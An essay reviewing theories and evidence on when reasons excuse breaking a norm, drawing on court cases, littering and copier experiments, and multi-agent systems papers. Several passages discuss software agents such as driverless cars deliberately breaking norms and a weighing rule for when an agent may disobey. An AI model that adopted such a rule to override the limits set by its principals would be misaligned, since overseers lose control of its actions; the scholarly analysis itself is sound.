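Suppose Clara has promised to have lunch with a friend. If the friend rings to say she no longer wants to meet, the promise is cancelled and Clara can stay at home with a clear conscience. If Clara instead misses the lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital, she has done the right thing, but the promise was still in force and the stranger's need overrode it. She should ring her friend as soon as she can, apologise and suggest another day.

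Exceptions cancel a norm in the cases they cover. If the meeting rule never applied to urgent calls, Alice's colleagues had no claim to her silence. Purposes usually work the same way, as with the wheelchair in the park. When two norms conflict, the weightier one only overrides the other, so Alice still owes her colleagues something. She should keep the call short or take it outside, and apologise. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, by Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), has the subtitle "Justifying Compliance and Violation", which fits overriding well because the overridden norm is still violated, even when the violation is justified.

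Overriding also explains why a more serious offence needs a better reason and why colleagues would mind Alice's third call more than her first, although both seemed to count against this view. The meeting norm stays in force even when another norm overrides it. A more important norm takes more to override, and Alice should break even a minor one as little as possible.

This brings the view closer to the theory of blame, since on both accounts Alice broke a norm and had a good reason. The two accounts still differ over whether her colleagues learned something only about Alice, or also learned that helping a sick parent takes priority over attending a meeting.

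The experiments cannot separate overriding from cancelling, because participants judged only whether an act was acceptable. Almost the same share of them accepted what the diabetic did as accepted what the man who had dropped his spoon did. Yet the diabetic would probably apologise to the people he passed, while the other man would just ask for a spoon. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) design a system for artificial agents that handles such questions in separate steps. It monitors behaviour, assesses what kind of disobedience has occurred, and then selects a response. Researchers could likewise ask participants in a queue experiment whether the person broke the rule, whether he was right to, and whether he owes anyone an apology. The answers about apologies would need careful reading, because many people apologise even when they are not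 at fault.

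## View three: the reasons for a deviation must pass a public test

Whether Alice's manager stops scowling may depend on whether he likes her, so his reaction doesn't settle whether she had a good reason to answer her phone. Her reason passes a public test if she could state it openly to the people she disturbed and they ought to accept it. If it passes, she doesn't deserve the scowl, whatever they feel about her.

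In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), Singh and Singh develop this view for software agents that act on people's behalf. They hold that "the legitimacy of a decision should determine the sanctions at play", not the other way round. Munindar Singh also proposed the five-element form of a norm.

In two examples from Slavkovik and colleagues, a driverless taxi breaks a 50 km/h speed limit, once on an empty road to arrive sooner and once because its passenger is having a medical emergency. If the software based the taxi's speed only on the risk of a fine, the taxi would speed whenever no camera was in sight, and a high enough fine would keep it to the limit even with a seriously ill passenger on board. To tell the two trips apart, the software needs a standard for good reasons that does not depend on the penalty.

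Observers need such a standard too. A colleague cannot work out whether to scowl at Alice by checking whether other people are scowling. If everyone knows the standard, Alice can apply it before she picks up the phone, and her colleagues can apply it afterwards.

Some deviations come from a company rather than from anyone on the spot. Singh and Singh mention that Tesla announced an "assertive" driving mode in which a car may roll through a stop, although traffic laws generally require it to halt completely. Under a public test, Tesla would need a reason that pedestrians at the junction could accept, and saving drivers a few seconds probably isn't one.

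The philosopher Bernard Gert sorted violations by what impartial and reasonable people would publicly allow. A violation is strongly justifiable if all of them would allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. Slavkovik and colleagues apply these categories to their examples, rating the emergency trip strongly justifiable and the trip on the empty road unjustifiable. Alice's call is probably weakly justifiable, because a fair-minded colleague could think she should have let it ring and phoned back from the corridor.

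### True, sincere and right

Gert's test does not specify what the impartial people should look at. Singh and Singh take their answer from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who speaks in public makes three claims that listeners may challenge. The objective claim is that the statement is true, the subjective claim is that the speaker means it, and the practical claim is that the statement is right in its social setting. Singh and Singh extend these claims from statements to actions.

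In their example, a self-driving car goes onto the wrong side of the road and explains that it did so to avoid a collision. The objective claim holds if there is evidence that a collision was imminent. The subjective claim holds if the car believed that a collision was imminent, even if the belief was wrong. The practical claim depends on the surroundings. If the car risked several head-on crashes in heavy traffic to avoid a minor bump, it should have stayed in its lane.

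Alice's colleagues could check the objective claim by asking to see her call log, though that would be rude. They can judge the practical claim for themselves, since they know how important the meeting was and how close she sat to the door, but they have to take her word for what she believed.

Singh and Singh say that a defensible action should satisfy all three claims. This is stricter than the path model of blame, under which Alice is still justified if her father was ringing about the television. In that case she was sincere and perhaps acted reasonably, but he was in no danger, so the objective claim fails. Singh and Singh are more lenient when they discuss the law, observing that officials may overlook speeding on the way to a hospital if the driver believed there was an emergency and harmed nobody. They do not explain how to treat a deviation that satisfies only two of the claims.

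### Whom the deviation serves

Singh and Singh also sort reasons by whom or what the deviation serves. The principal is the person an agent directly represents or assists, such as a car's passenger (they say "primary stakeholder"). They give four kinds of reason, each with a car as its example:

- **The principal's interests:** the car crosses the solid lines to avoid an accident that might injure its passenger.
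- **The principal's values:** the car drives at night with its headlights off, so that snooping neighbours cannot tell when its passenger comes and goes.
- **The public interest:** a private car stops another vehicle from merging into traffic and obstructing an ambulance, although private cars have no authority to block anyone.
- **Protest:** the car blocks a foreign dignitary's path over human-rights violations in his country and over domestic laws that favour senior politicians.

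A reason can belong to one of these kinds and still fail the test. Privacy, for example, looks like a poor reason to switch off a car's headlights, because the car could easily hit a cyclist. Singh and Singh therefore present each kind of reason as an argument that other people can attack. For an agent with a client, the argument is that the agent ought to protect its client's interest, that breaking this norm is one way to do so, and that the agent should therefore break it. The conclusion stands until someone shows that one of these three claims fails.

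Singh and Singh apply this test to the case of a volunteer who fills in loan applications for poor borrowers who struggle to read and write. He has to report their incomes truthfully but overstates one client's income. If he does this to get her an expensive house, he may sincerely think he is helping, but the objective claim fails because he locks her into payments she cannot afford. If he does it to make up for the bank's bias against minorities, they think the same false figure may satisfy all three claims.

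The verdict on the bank's bias is hard to reconcile with a public test. The volunteer could not state his reason to the bank, because the false figure works only as long as the bank believes it. If he challenged the bank's bias openly, he could state his reason to anyone, but he would then be protesting instead of giving a false figure.

### Reasons that went to court

Singh and Singh look for evidence in court cases instead of surveys. They argue that people who answer a survey have nothing at stake and that the wording of a question can sway their answers. In court, opposing lawyers contest a reason for days or weeks, often before a jury of ordinary people.

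Their first case began on 13 November 1904, when Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain in Vermont with his wife and two children. A violent storm blew up, and he tied his boat to Henry Putnam's private dock. Putnam's caretaker untied it. The storm drove the boat onto the shore, destroying it and injuring the family. Ploof sued, and Putnam's lawyers answered that Ploof had no case even if all of this was true.

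The Supreme Court of Vermont disagreed. Munson (1908), in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, wrote for the court that necessity can justify entering another person's land, above all to save lives. He cited as precedent an old English case in which a barge with 47 passengers was caught in a storm, and one passenger lawfully threw another's casket overboard to keep the barge afloat. Putnam's side also objected that Ploof had not ruled out mooring somewhere else just as safe, much as Alice's manager might ask why she didn't step outside. Munson left that question for the trial.

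Singh and Singh classify the case under the objective claim because they treat the storm as an established fact. But Munson ruled before anyone had proved there was a storm. He decided that a storm, if there was one, would justify the mooring, which is closer to the practical claim. A jury heard the evidence in 1909 and found for Ploof. The court therefore considered the rightness of the reason and its truth at different stages, which supports keeping the two claims apart.

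The case also shows how legitimacy determines the sanction. The caretaker's job included keeping trespassers off the island, and casting off their ropes would ordinarily have been lawful. When Putnam appealed, Powers (1910) explained in *Ploof v. Putnam* that it was unlawful in these circumstances and that Putnam had to answer for it. Ploof had a good enough reason to be there, so the side that enforced the norm ended up paying. Munson's precedents treat necessity as cancelling the norm, not just overriding it, so a traveller who crosses a field because something has suddenly blocked the road is not a trespasser.

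Confidentiality justified a therapist's silence in one court case but not in another. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), a therapist refused to hand over notes from her sessions with a police officer who had shot and killed someone. The US Supreme Court accepted that she owed her client confidentiality. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a man named Poddar told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychiatrist warned some campus police officers but not Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that her parents had grounds for a claim. Singh and Singh attribute the different outcomes to the imminent danger in *Tarasoff*, which was absent in *Jaffee*.

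The third reason comes from Jack Phillips, a Colorado baker who refused on religious grounds to provide a cake for a same-sex wedding. Singh and Singh argue that his reason was sincere but failed the practical claim, because the law forbids such discrimination. But according to the National Constitution Center's summary, the US Supreme Court ruled for Phillips by seven votes to two because the state's civil rights commission had appeared hostile to his religious beliefs. The court declined to settle how to weigh religious freedom against civil rights in general. Kennedy (2018), in *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission*, also pointed out that the commission had treated other bakers' cases differently.

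Something similar happened to the boxer Muhammad Ali, whom Singh and Singh offer as their example of protest. Ali refused to join the army during the Vietnam War. By their account, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the draft board had given no reason for denying him an exemption as a conscientious objector. In both cases, the officials who judged the man's reason had failed to meet their own obligation to consider it fairly and explain why they rejected it. Neither court ruling endorsed the reason itself.

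### Exceptions, protesters and trolls

A pass-or-fail test may be too crude, because a protester and a troll both break a norm openly but should be treated differently. Slavkovik and colleagues divide intentional violations, which they call disobedience, into four types. The table gives their main examples and the response they propose for each.

| Type | Example | Wants others to see it? | What the agent offers | Response |
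|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | No | No justification | A sanction, and a check on whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds with a passenger in a medical emergency | Doesn't mind | A justification | The institution records the breach and waives or reduces the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of female nipples, because the ban also affects breast self-examination and breastfeeding | Yes | A case for changing the norm | A sanction, and a record of the protest for those who review the norm |
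| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that he can afford the fines | Yes | Nothing | A sanction, with no say in reforming the norm |

Civil disobedience complicates the idea that legitimacy should determine the sanction. The activists may be right about the ban and still receive a penalty by default, but their reason means the institution must also consider whether the norm is a good one. Slavkovik and colleagues treat willingness to accept the penalty as one sign that someone is protesting rather than just trying to get away with a violation.

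One proposed system sorts violations in three steps. It first records each event, including the circumstances, the evidence and any argument the agent offers, and determines which norms applied and whether the agent broke one. If information is missing, the system collects more before continuing. It then checks that the argument is relevant, fits the agent's account and does not contradict reliable evidence. Finally, if the argument is a valid justification and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, the system marks the norm as broken but the sanction as waived.

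In the second step, the system assigns every remaining violation to exactly one class:

1. A valid excuse makes the violation unintentional.
2. A public declaration makes it civil disobedience if the agent presents it as a protest, makes a valid case for reform and accepts the sanction.
3. A public declaration with no reason at all makes it trolling if there are also signs such as boasting and the agent seems to want the sanction.
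4. Anything else counts as direct disobedience.

The third step is the response. If new evidence turns up, the system can change the class, but it has to record the change.

Under these rules, Alice would probably get a waiver because nothing contradicts her explanation, but a well-prepared lie would probably get one too. Unlike in Munson's view of Ploof, the system would still record that Alice broke the norm. Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them so that leniency does not hide how often people break a norm. A team could then notice that it had waived the phone rule ten times in a month and decide to rewrite the rule.

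For unintentional violations, they mention five kinds of excuse from *Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks* (Boella, van der Torre and Villata, 2009). Alice could plead ignorance ("I didn't know we'd started"), which is an epistemic excuse, or inability ("It won't switch off"), which is a power-based excuse. She could rank one norm above another ("My father comes first"), which is a norm-based excuse, or dispute what the norm covers ("This is a chat, not a meeting"), which is a counts-as excuse. She could also appeal to what others do ("Everyone takes calls"), which is a social excuse. Boella and colleagues judge excuses by whether they preserve other people's trust, and suggest that norm-based excuses do this better than counts-as excuses.

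These kinds don't fit neatly into the system. If someone says she answered the phone because her father comes first, she answered it on purpose, and in Austin's terms she is offering a justification. Slavkovik and colleagues do not distinguish the five kinds in their design and leave that to later work.

They also describe how an agent could decide whether to disobey. The agent compares its options in pairs. For each pair, JW(a‖b) is the total weight of the reasons in favour of choosing a over b, and RW(b‖a) is the total weight of the reasons against choosing a over b. Option a is acceptable against option b if

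JW(a‖b) ≥ RW(b‖a).

An activist is deciding whether to post the banned image publicly. Public health, the prospect of reform and openness count in favour, with a total weight of 8. The risk of a ban and the value of general compliance count against, with a total weight of 3, so posting is acceptable. Slavkovik and colleagues made up these numbers to illustrate the method. Because the risk of a ban is included, the expected sanction still influences what the activist does, even if it has no bearing on whether the act is legitimate.

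The paper has no empirical test. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would not have revealed more weaknesses than their analysis did. That may be true of the logic, but the analysis does not show whether people or programs could reliably tell the four types apart, or whether those who receive these responses would think them fair.

### From the courtroom to the meeting room

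Hardly anyone goes to court over a social norm. In a history of Ploof's case in *Cases in Context*, Vogel (2001) notes that most disputes never reach a lawyer. Ploof claimed $3,000, won $650, and had to get through two more appeals in 1910 before he could collect. A team doesn't have time to examine every phone call with even a fraction of that care.

Singh and Singh acknowledge that court cases are unusual, since people settle the clear ones informally, but they see this as an advantage. They appeal to the critical incident technique, a method from psychology that uses extreme cases to find criteria that also apply to ordinary ones. Judges may need weeks to work out that confidentiality gives way when a client is about to hurt someone, but an office worker who has promised to keep a colleague's secret can then apply the same idea in a moment.

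This reply works better for identifying what matters than for deciding how much it matters. A storm that threatens four lives is an easy case once the facts are known, but it gives little help with a sick father and a dull meeting. Singh and Singh also found no court case in which someone broke a norm because they sincerely believed their own interests were at risk. They suggest that officials waive such violations or that nobody reports them. Everyday cases like Alice's call are much closer to these missing cases than to Ploof's mooring.

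Experiments can fill part of this gap. The queue study by Awad and colleagues linked acceptability to the harm done to others, which the practical claim covers. But participants took the cutter's reason as given, so the study does not show whether people check truth and sincerity separately.

### Whose reasons count

A public test may also favour people who argue well or whose values the majority shares. Ploof's history gives some support to this worry. Putnam was a millionaire, while Ploof's family was poor and lived on its boat. The family was also of French Canadian ancestry, and French Canadians faced widespread prejudice in Vermont. Owners of summer homes called the family pirates and accused it of stealing. Vogel concludes that the caretaker cast off the boat because he knew the family's reputation, which the court's opinions do not mention.

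Ploof's reason failed on the dock, although the storm was obvious and he protested. It later succeeded in court because his opponents had to answer it there. This favours a formal test, but Ploof needed a lawyer to get to court. Vogel cannot tell how he afforded one, and she suspects that the lawyer took his fee from the award.

Courts can share the prejudices of the people around them. Vogel also describes *O'Brien v. Cunard*, in which a 17-year-old Irish immigrant sued a shipping line over a smallpox vaccination. The court found that she had agreed to it by holding up her arm. It left out that the crew had herded the steerage passengers before the doctor, that nobody could leave without his permission, and that the signs about vaccination used language she did not understand.

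Singh and Singh admit that their theories and cases reflect a Western democratic perspective, and that personal interests may be a weaker reason in collectivist cultures. They suggest that an agent could judge by whichever cultural perspective applies. This might help a traveller, but it does little for a minority within a country, because somebody still has to decide which perspective applies.

Supporters of this view have a better reply in the practical claim, which they think should depend partly on whether a deviation harms a group that has suffered discrimination. Their example is *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), in which the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a rule that kept a qualified man out of the legal profession because he was not a citizen. On this approach, a majority's comfort with a norm would not be enough to make the norm legitimate. A duty to give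 reasons also protects unpopular people, since Phillips and Ali both won by showing that officials had handled their cases badly.

Slavkovik and colleagues have not yet built that protection into their system. They assume the institution makes no mistakes and leave the right to contest its decisions to future work. They also leave out whistleblowers, who may have good reason to stay anonymous. An activist who posts a banned picture in protest but is too frightened to say so in public would count as directly disobedient, like the taxi that speeds on an empty road.

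## View four: reasons are cheap to give, and accepting them weakens the norm

In the system that Slavkovik and colleagues propose, a well-prepared lie would probably earn the same waiver as Alice's true story. Sceptics about explanations start from this problem. It is easy to say "my father is ill", and nobody else in the meeting knows who was on the line. If saying so stops the others from scowling, anyone who wants to take a call has a reason to say it, true or not.

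They also object that accepting exceptions weakens the norm even when everyone's reasons are true. Colleagues who see Alice answer her phone without a penalty learn that people in this team answer their phones. Ben then takes his mother's call, and the next person may take a routine call from a garage. On Bicchieri's definition, people follow a social norm provided they think enough others follow it, and every accepted exception is visible evidence that others don't. In one simulation, a society of phone users ends up with the rule "always ring".

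### What a claim is worth when some people lie

Some invented numbers illustrate the first complaint. Suppose 100 people answer their phones in meetings, and 20 of them have a good reason and give it. If none of the other 80 lies, every claim of urgency is true. If a quarter of them lie, there are 20 true claims and 20 false ones, so each claim has an even chance of being true. If all 80 lie, only 20 of the 100 claims are true. A listener then learns nothing from a claim, because the chance of a good reason was already 20% before anyone spoke.

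In general, let q be the share of deviations with a good reason and f the share of the others whose authors falsely claim one. The chance that a claim is true is

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

With q = 0.2, the chance that a claim is true is 1 at f = 0, 0.5 at f = 0.25 and 0.2 at f = 1. These figures assume the number of deviations stays the same. If easy acceptance leads people to make another 100 calls without a good reason, q falls to 0.1. If everyone then claims urgency, the chance that a claim is true also falls to 0.1.

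Whether lying pays depends on what happens to liars. Let S be the sanction for an unexplained deviation, L the added penalty for a caught lie, and v the chance that someone checks the claim and finds out the truth. A person without a good reason pays S if she admits it. If she lies, she pays nothing when nobody checks and S + L when somebody does, which comes to v(S + L) on average. Lying therefore does not pay when

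v > S / (S + L).

If the ordinary sanction S is 1 and the added penalty for lying L is 3, colleagues have to check more than a quarter of all claims to deter lying. If a caught liar gets only the scowl she would have got anyway, L is zero, and even checking every claim leaves her no worse off than if she had been honest. A harsher ordinary sanction requires more checking, because a liar gains more by avoiding it. If S rises to 3 and L stays at 3, colleagues have to check more than half of all claims.

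Colleagues could also discount what they hear. Suppose half of all claims are true, and colleagues give half a scowl for any claim they haven't checked. A successful lie now spares the liar only 0.5, while getting caught still adds 3, so the threshold falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 3), or one claim in seven. The drawback is that Alice, who told the truth, also gets half a scowl.

### Sanctioning everyone alike

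A stricter sceptic would disapprove of everyone who breaks the norm, whatever reason they give. This has advantages. Nobody gains by lying, nobody has to check whether an excuse such as a sick father is true, and people who explain themselves badly are treated the same as those who do it well. The norm also stays visible, since every violation meets with disapproval.

Alice would still take an important call. If her father might need an ambulance, she will answer and put up with the scowl, whereas someone whose brother wants to chat will let the phone ring. People weigh the sanction against their need without having to tell anyone what the need is. Similarly, the Virginia game warden accepted the hunter's excuse but still gave him a citation.

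But sanctioning people even when they give a reason affects some more than others. A senior manager can ignore a scowl that a new recruit would dread, and a sanction heavy enough to deter the manager might also deter Alice from taking an urgent call. Others may also start to blame colleagues who keep scowling at someone whose father really is in hospital. The policy is easiest to defend where the sanction is mild and the reasons are hard to check, as is generally the case with phones in meetings.

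### Beliefs that suit the believer

People who give bad reasons may believe them, having persuaded themselves first. Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2023) studied this in *It's not a lie if you believe the norm does not apply*, using an experiment where participants could earn money by lying. They examined beliefs about what other people do separately from beliefs about what other people approve of, the two kinds of expectation in Bicchieri's definition of a norm.

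In an earlier version of the study, Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019) report that participants who knew a dice task was coming convinced themselves that lying was widespread, but not that people minded it less. Believing that most people disapproved of lying did not keep them from doing it.

In Bicchieri and colleagues' explanation, if most people behave honestly, they almost certainly disapprove of lying. But disapproval is weak evidence of honesty, because people can disapprove of lying and still lie. Someone looking for an excuse to lie can therefore keep believing that everybody condemns lying, as long as she also believes that everybody does it.

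"Everyone takes calls" is an excuse of this kind. Ben may remember Alice's call vividly and forget the many meetings in which phones rang and nobody answered. If so, he believes what he is saying, and a colleague who checks only for lies will miss the problem. The dice experiment concerned what people believed before they lied themselves. Extending it to a team that accepts explanations is an inference, but a plausible one, because each accepted call gives Ben another example to remember.

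People who punish violations also seem to depend on such beliefs. Dimant and Gesche (2021) found that how people punished lies closely followed how they perceived the norm, and that messages about the norm changed these perceptions most where the norm had been vague. Few teams have spelled out their rule about phones. If accepting reasons for several calls in a row makes the rule look weaker, colleagues may stop scowling even at people who give no reason.

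### What people do when they see a norm broken

The best-known evidence that violations spread comes from studies of littering. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve of), roughly the same division as Bicchieri's. It predicts that people will follow whichever norm has their attention.

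In their first experiment, they tucked handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched from hiding what 139 returning visitors did with them. When the floor was already covered in rubbish, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean. Some visitors had just seen an accomplice of the experimenters drop a handbill. This raised littering from 32% to 54% in the dirty garage, as a sceptic would predict, but lowered it from 14% to 6% in the clean one. Neither change was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between them was.

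Cialdini and colleagues then looked for a clearer case of a single violation that makes people behave better. They put fliers in the mailboxes of a women's dormitory and observed 484 residents. When the floor was clean, 10.7% littered. Only 3.6% did when the floor was clean except for a hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind, and 26.7% did when the floor was covered in rubbish. The lone rind seems to have drawn attention to how tidy everybody else had been.

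One violation may be harmless even when several are not. On a path in an amusement park, 18% of visitors littered when the ground was clean, 10% when there was one handbill on it, and about 40% as the handbills accumulated. Cialdini and colleagues think that littering starts to increase with the second piece. By analogy, Alice's call might remind her colleagues how quiet their meetings usually are, and the norm would start to weaken with Ben's. But a single violation may not reliably have this benefit. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to add to it.

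In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) tested whether signs that others have broken one norm encourage people to break another. They ran six field experiments in Groningen, the Netherlands, each comparing an orderly setting with one in which people could see or hear that somebody had broken a rule.

| Setting | The violation people noticed | What they then did | Orderly setting | Disorderly setting | People observed (orderly, disorderly) |
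|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley with parked bicycles | Graffiti beside a sign forbidding it | Littered a flyer | 33% | 69% | 77, 77 |
| Fenced-off car park | Bicycles locked to the fence against police orders | Went through a forbidden gap | 27% | 82% | 44, 49 |
| Supermarket garage | Shopping trolleys left lying about | Littered a flyer | 30% | 58% | 60, 60 |
| Bicycle shed | The sound of illegal firecrackers | Littered a flyer | 52% | 80% | 50, 46 |
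| Mailbox with a €5 note showing in an envelope | Graffiti on the mailbox | Stole the envelope | 13% | 27% | 71, 60 |
| The same mailbox | Litter on the ground | Stole the envelope | 13% | 25% | 71, 72 |

Imitation cannot explain these results, because nobody at the mailbox had seen a theft. Keizer and colleagues propose that people weigh the goal of behaving properly against comfort and gain, and that signs of other people's disregard for norms weaken that goal. If they are right, people on a team that grows lax about phones may also start arriving late.

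The numbers may be too striking to trust. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) lists confounding factors, possible observer bias, a lack of rules for scoring behaviour, and no check that two observers would score it alike. It also argues that the statistical tests were too prone to false positives, partly because of repeated testing and non-independent observations. The theft results have the least margin for such errors. For the litter around the mailbox, Keizer and colleagues report a chi-square value of 3.545 and a p-value of 0.047, but a standard test of this kind needs a value of 3.84 to reach the 5% level.

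Later work suggests a real but weaker effect. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, notes that researchers have replicated the study in several other European countries. The largest follow-up described here, *Broken windows revisited* (2017), covered 12,528 people in 84 field experiments across 33 neighbourhoods and found a smaller effect than the original experiments did, one that varied with the neighbourhood and the person. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* collects laboratory studies of games about sharing, lying and paying into a common fund, in which many people cooperate only as long as others do.

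None of this shows that small violations lead to serious crime, as the "broken windows" theory of policing holds. Systematic reviews discussed in Scholars Strategy Network's *How Broken Windows Do—and Do Not—Matter* found little support for that theory or for zero-tolerance policing. The sceptic's case for scowling at a ringing phone doesn't depend on the theory, because the sceptic is worried only that more phones will ring.

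A larger gap in the sceptic's argument is that nobody in the litter experiments explained anything. People saw rubbish, graffiti or a dropped handbill, and had no reason to think there was a good excuse for it. The experiments support the claim that unexplained violations can spread, but the sceptic still needs to show that violations also spread when people accept an explanation for them.

### Checking, reputation and the cost of telling

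Defenders of explanations reply that colleagues can check whether they are true. The threshold calculated above is modest if caught liars lose a good deal, and colleagues can check without asking for a call log. A colleague may run into Alice's father at the shops, or ask a month later how he is. Still, many claims about family and health will never be checked, and Scott and Lyman thought listeners were least likely to question claims of this kind.

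Reputation partly replaces checking, because urgent calls are rare. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one colleague in ten is a habitual liar who claims an urgent call in half of all meetings, while honest colleagues have one in every twenty meetings. The chance that the speaker is a liar is about 53% after one claim and about 92% after claims in two consecutive meetings.

That calculation treats each call as independent of the last, but a father who is ill this week will probably be ill next week. Honest claims therefore come in clusters, and Alice would look like a liar by her second call. She can protect herself by telling her colleagues beforehand that she may have to answer. Strangers in a queue don't have that option, and they won't see one another again, so reputation helps them much less.

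The loss of privacy is a weaker safeguard than it first appears. Alice gave up some privacy when she mentioned her father's health, and people may hesitate to do that for a trivial call. But a burden makes a claim more believable only if it is heavier for liars than for honest people. Someone who invents a sick father reveals nothing true about her family. Her burden comes later, when colleagues ask after him and she has to keep the story going.

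The litter experiments did not vary any of these safeguards. They are more relevant to another reply, that a person who explains a violation affirms the norm.

### Can an explanation affirm the norm?

If someone takes a call there without explaining why, colleagues may think the norm has lapsed, but someone who says "Sorry, I know we don't take calls in here, but my father is ill" reminds them of it.

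Cialdini and colleagues found some indirect evidence by accident. One windy day, the rubbish they had scattered in the hospital garage blew against a wall, as if someone had swept it there. Their accomplice dropped a handbill as usual, but almost nobody else littered. They then tested the effect on 127 visitors. With rubbish scattered across the floor, the accomplice's handbill raised littering from 33% to 45%. With the rubbish swept into piles, it lowered littering from 29% to 18%. Again, only the contrast between the two changes was reliable. The same act amid the same amount of rubbish had opposite effects, depending on whether there was a sign that somebody disapproved. Cialdini and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may instead have thought especially badly of a person who would litter next to swept piles, and not wanted to be like him.

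Correcting a violation may do more to support norms than not committing one. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2013), in *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, had an accomplice drop a bag of oranges in front of people walking alone on a clean street. When nothing else had happened, 40% helped to pick them up. This rose to 64% among people who had just seen another accomplice drop an empty can and retrieve it, and to 82% among those who had passed someone sweeping up other people's litter. In a similar experiment in a clean alley, 20% of people on their own stood up a fallen bicycle, compared with 34% of those who had just seen the can dropped and retrieved. Each of these groups had 50 to 66 people. The experiments again relied on a hidden observer, so some of the earlier doubts about scoring may apply to them.

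Retrieving a can undoes the violation, however, whereas Alice can only talk about her phone call. An excuse shows disapproval of the act, much as the swept piles did, but Ben also learns from a justification when he may break the rule. The reply is therefore more convincing for excuses than for justifications.

A sceptic can also use the swept litter to argue the opposite. Presumably visitors took the piles as a sign that other people objected to the rubbish, not that the litterers were sorry. In a meeting, the nearest equivalent is a scowl, and Alice's colleagues stop scowling when they accept her reason. The garage would be a good place to test this. The accomplice could drop a handbill in silence, with an excuse or with a justification, and a second accomplice could either accept the reason or object anyway. The experimenters would then count how many visitors littered in each case.

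## Do people sanction less when a person or a robot explains?

Nobody in the litter experiments gave a reason for dropping anything. Other researchers have kept the deviation the same and varied the explanation, first with people and later with robots. If an explanation works by changing how observers judge the person, or by showing them that another norm applied, a good reason should help much more than a poor one. A sceptic would expect almost any reason to be enough. Supporters of a public test care more about what listeners ought to accept than what they do accept, but their test would be of little use if people could not tell a good reason from a bad one.

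Few of these experiments measure sanctions directly. Most measure whether people grant a favour, or how much they blame or trust someone. A colleague who blames Alice slightly less may still sanction her, for example by scowling.

### An empty reason at the copier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the best-known experiment, which took place at a photocopier in a New York university library. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to put money in the machine and asked to go first. The experimenter had 5 or 20 pages to copy and gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The last is empty because everyone who uses a copier has to make copies. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if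 the experimenter had more.

| Favour | Agreed after no reason | Agreed after the empty reason | Agreed after the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for a large favour it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues conclude that people often follow a script, roughly "a favour plus a reason means yes", without considering the content of the reason. They start to consider it when the favour would inconvenience them.

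These groups were small. For the small favour, 14 people agreed after the empty reason and nine after no reason, so the famous result depends on a difference of five people. Langer and colleagues found a statistically reliable difference between everyone who heard a reason and those who heard none, but an exact test of the empty reason against no reason gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 5% threshold. For the large favour, 10 of 24 people agreed after the real reason, compared with 12 of 50 in the other two groups, and this difference was not significant at that threshold either. One of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses.

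Langer and colleagues looked for the same habit in how people answer their post. They sent out a pointless questionnaire with a covering letter whose form was either familiar or slightly odd. Doctors returned the questionnaire more often when the letter's form was familiar (55% against 32%), but people picked from the telephone directory tended to do the opposite (20% against 37%). Langer and colleagues suggest that the two groups were used to different kinds of letters. They may be right, but they came to this explanation only after seeing the results.

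Applied researchers have long cited the copier study. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) lists 1,514 citations, 55 of them from 2023, but its author had to search for a replication and found Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). That paper reports four studies, three of them at copying machines. In the first study, with 82 people, some kinds of reason led to less compliance than others. If people checked only whether they had heard a reason, the kind of reason should have made no difference.

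The experimenter at the copier was making what Goffman calls a request. No deviation had taken place yet, and the person at the machine could refuse. Alice explained herself afterwards, when her colleagues could no longer prevent the interruption. With that reservation, the empty reason is hard to reconcile with the two views on which explanations inform people. The listener learns nothing from "I have to make copies" about how much the speaker needs the machine, or about any exception or competing norm. Alice's equivalent would be "I answered because my phone was ringing."

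The small favour gives the sceptic some support, because an empty reason was enough to get people to agree. But a sceptic worries mainly about norms that are worth protecting, and the empty reason had no effect when the favour was large. The small favour also illustrates why supporters of a public test don't trust listeners' reactions as a guide to legitimacy, since 14 of 15 people accepted a reason that could not have justified anything.

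Politeness might also explain the result. Someone who gives any reason acknowledges that she needs one, and people may return the courtesy when doing so takes only a minute. If so, the listeners noticed that the reason was empty but didn't mind.

### Explanations at work

Much more evidence comes from organisations, where managers explain decisions that employees dislike. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's meta-analysis, *To justify or excuse?* (2003), combined results from 54 independent samples. It found that explanations strongly affected how fairly people thought they had been treated and how they responded. Excuses worked better than justifications. Explanations helped more after bad outcomes than good ones, and more when people's material interests, relationships or moral principles were involved.

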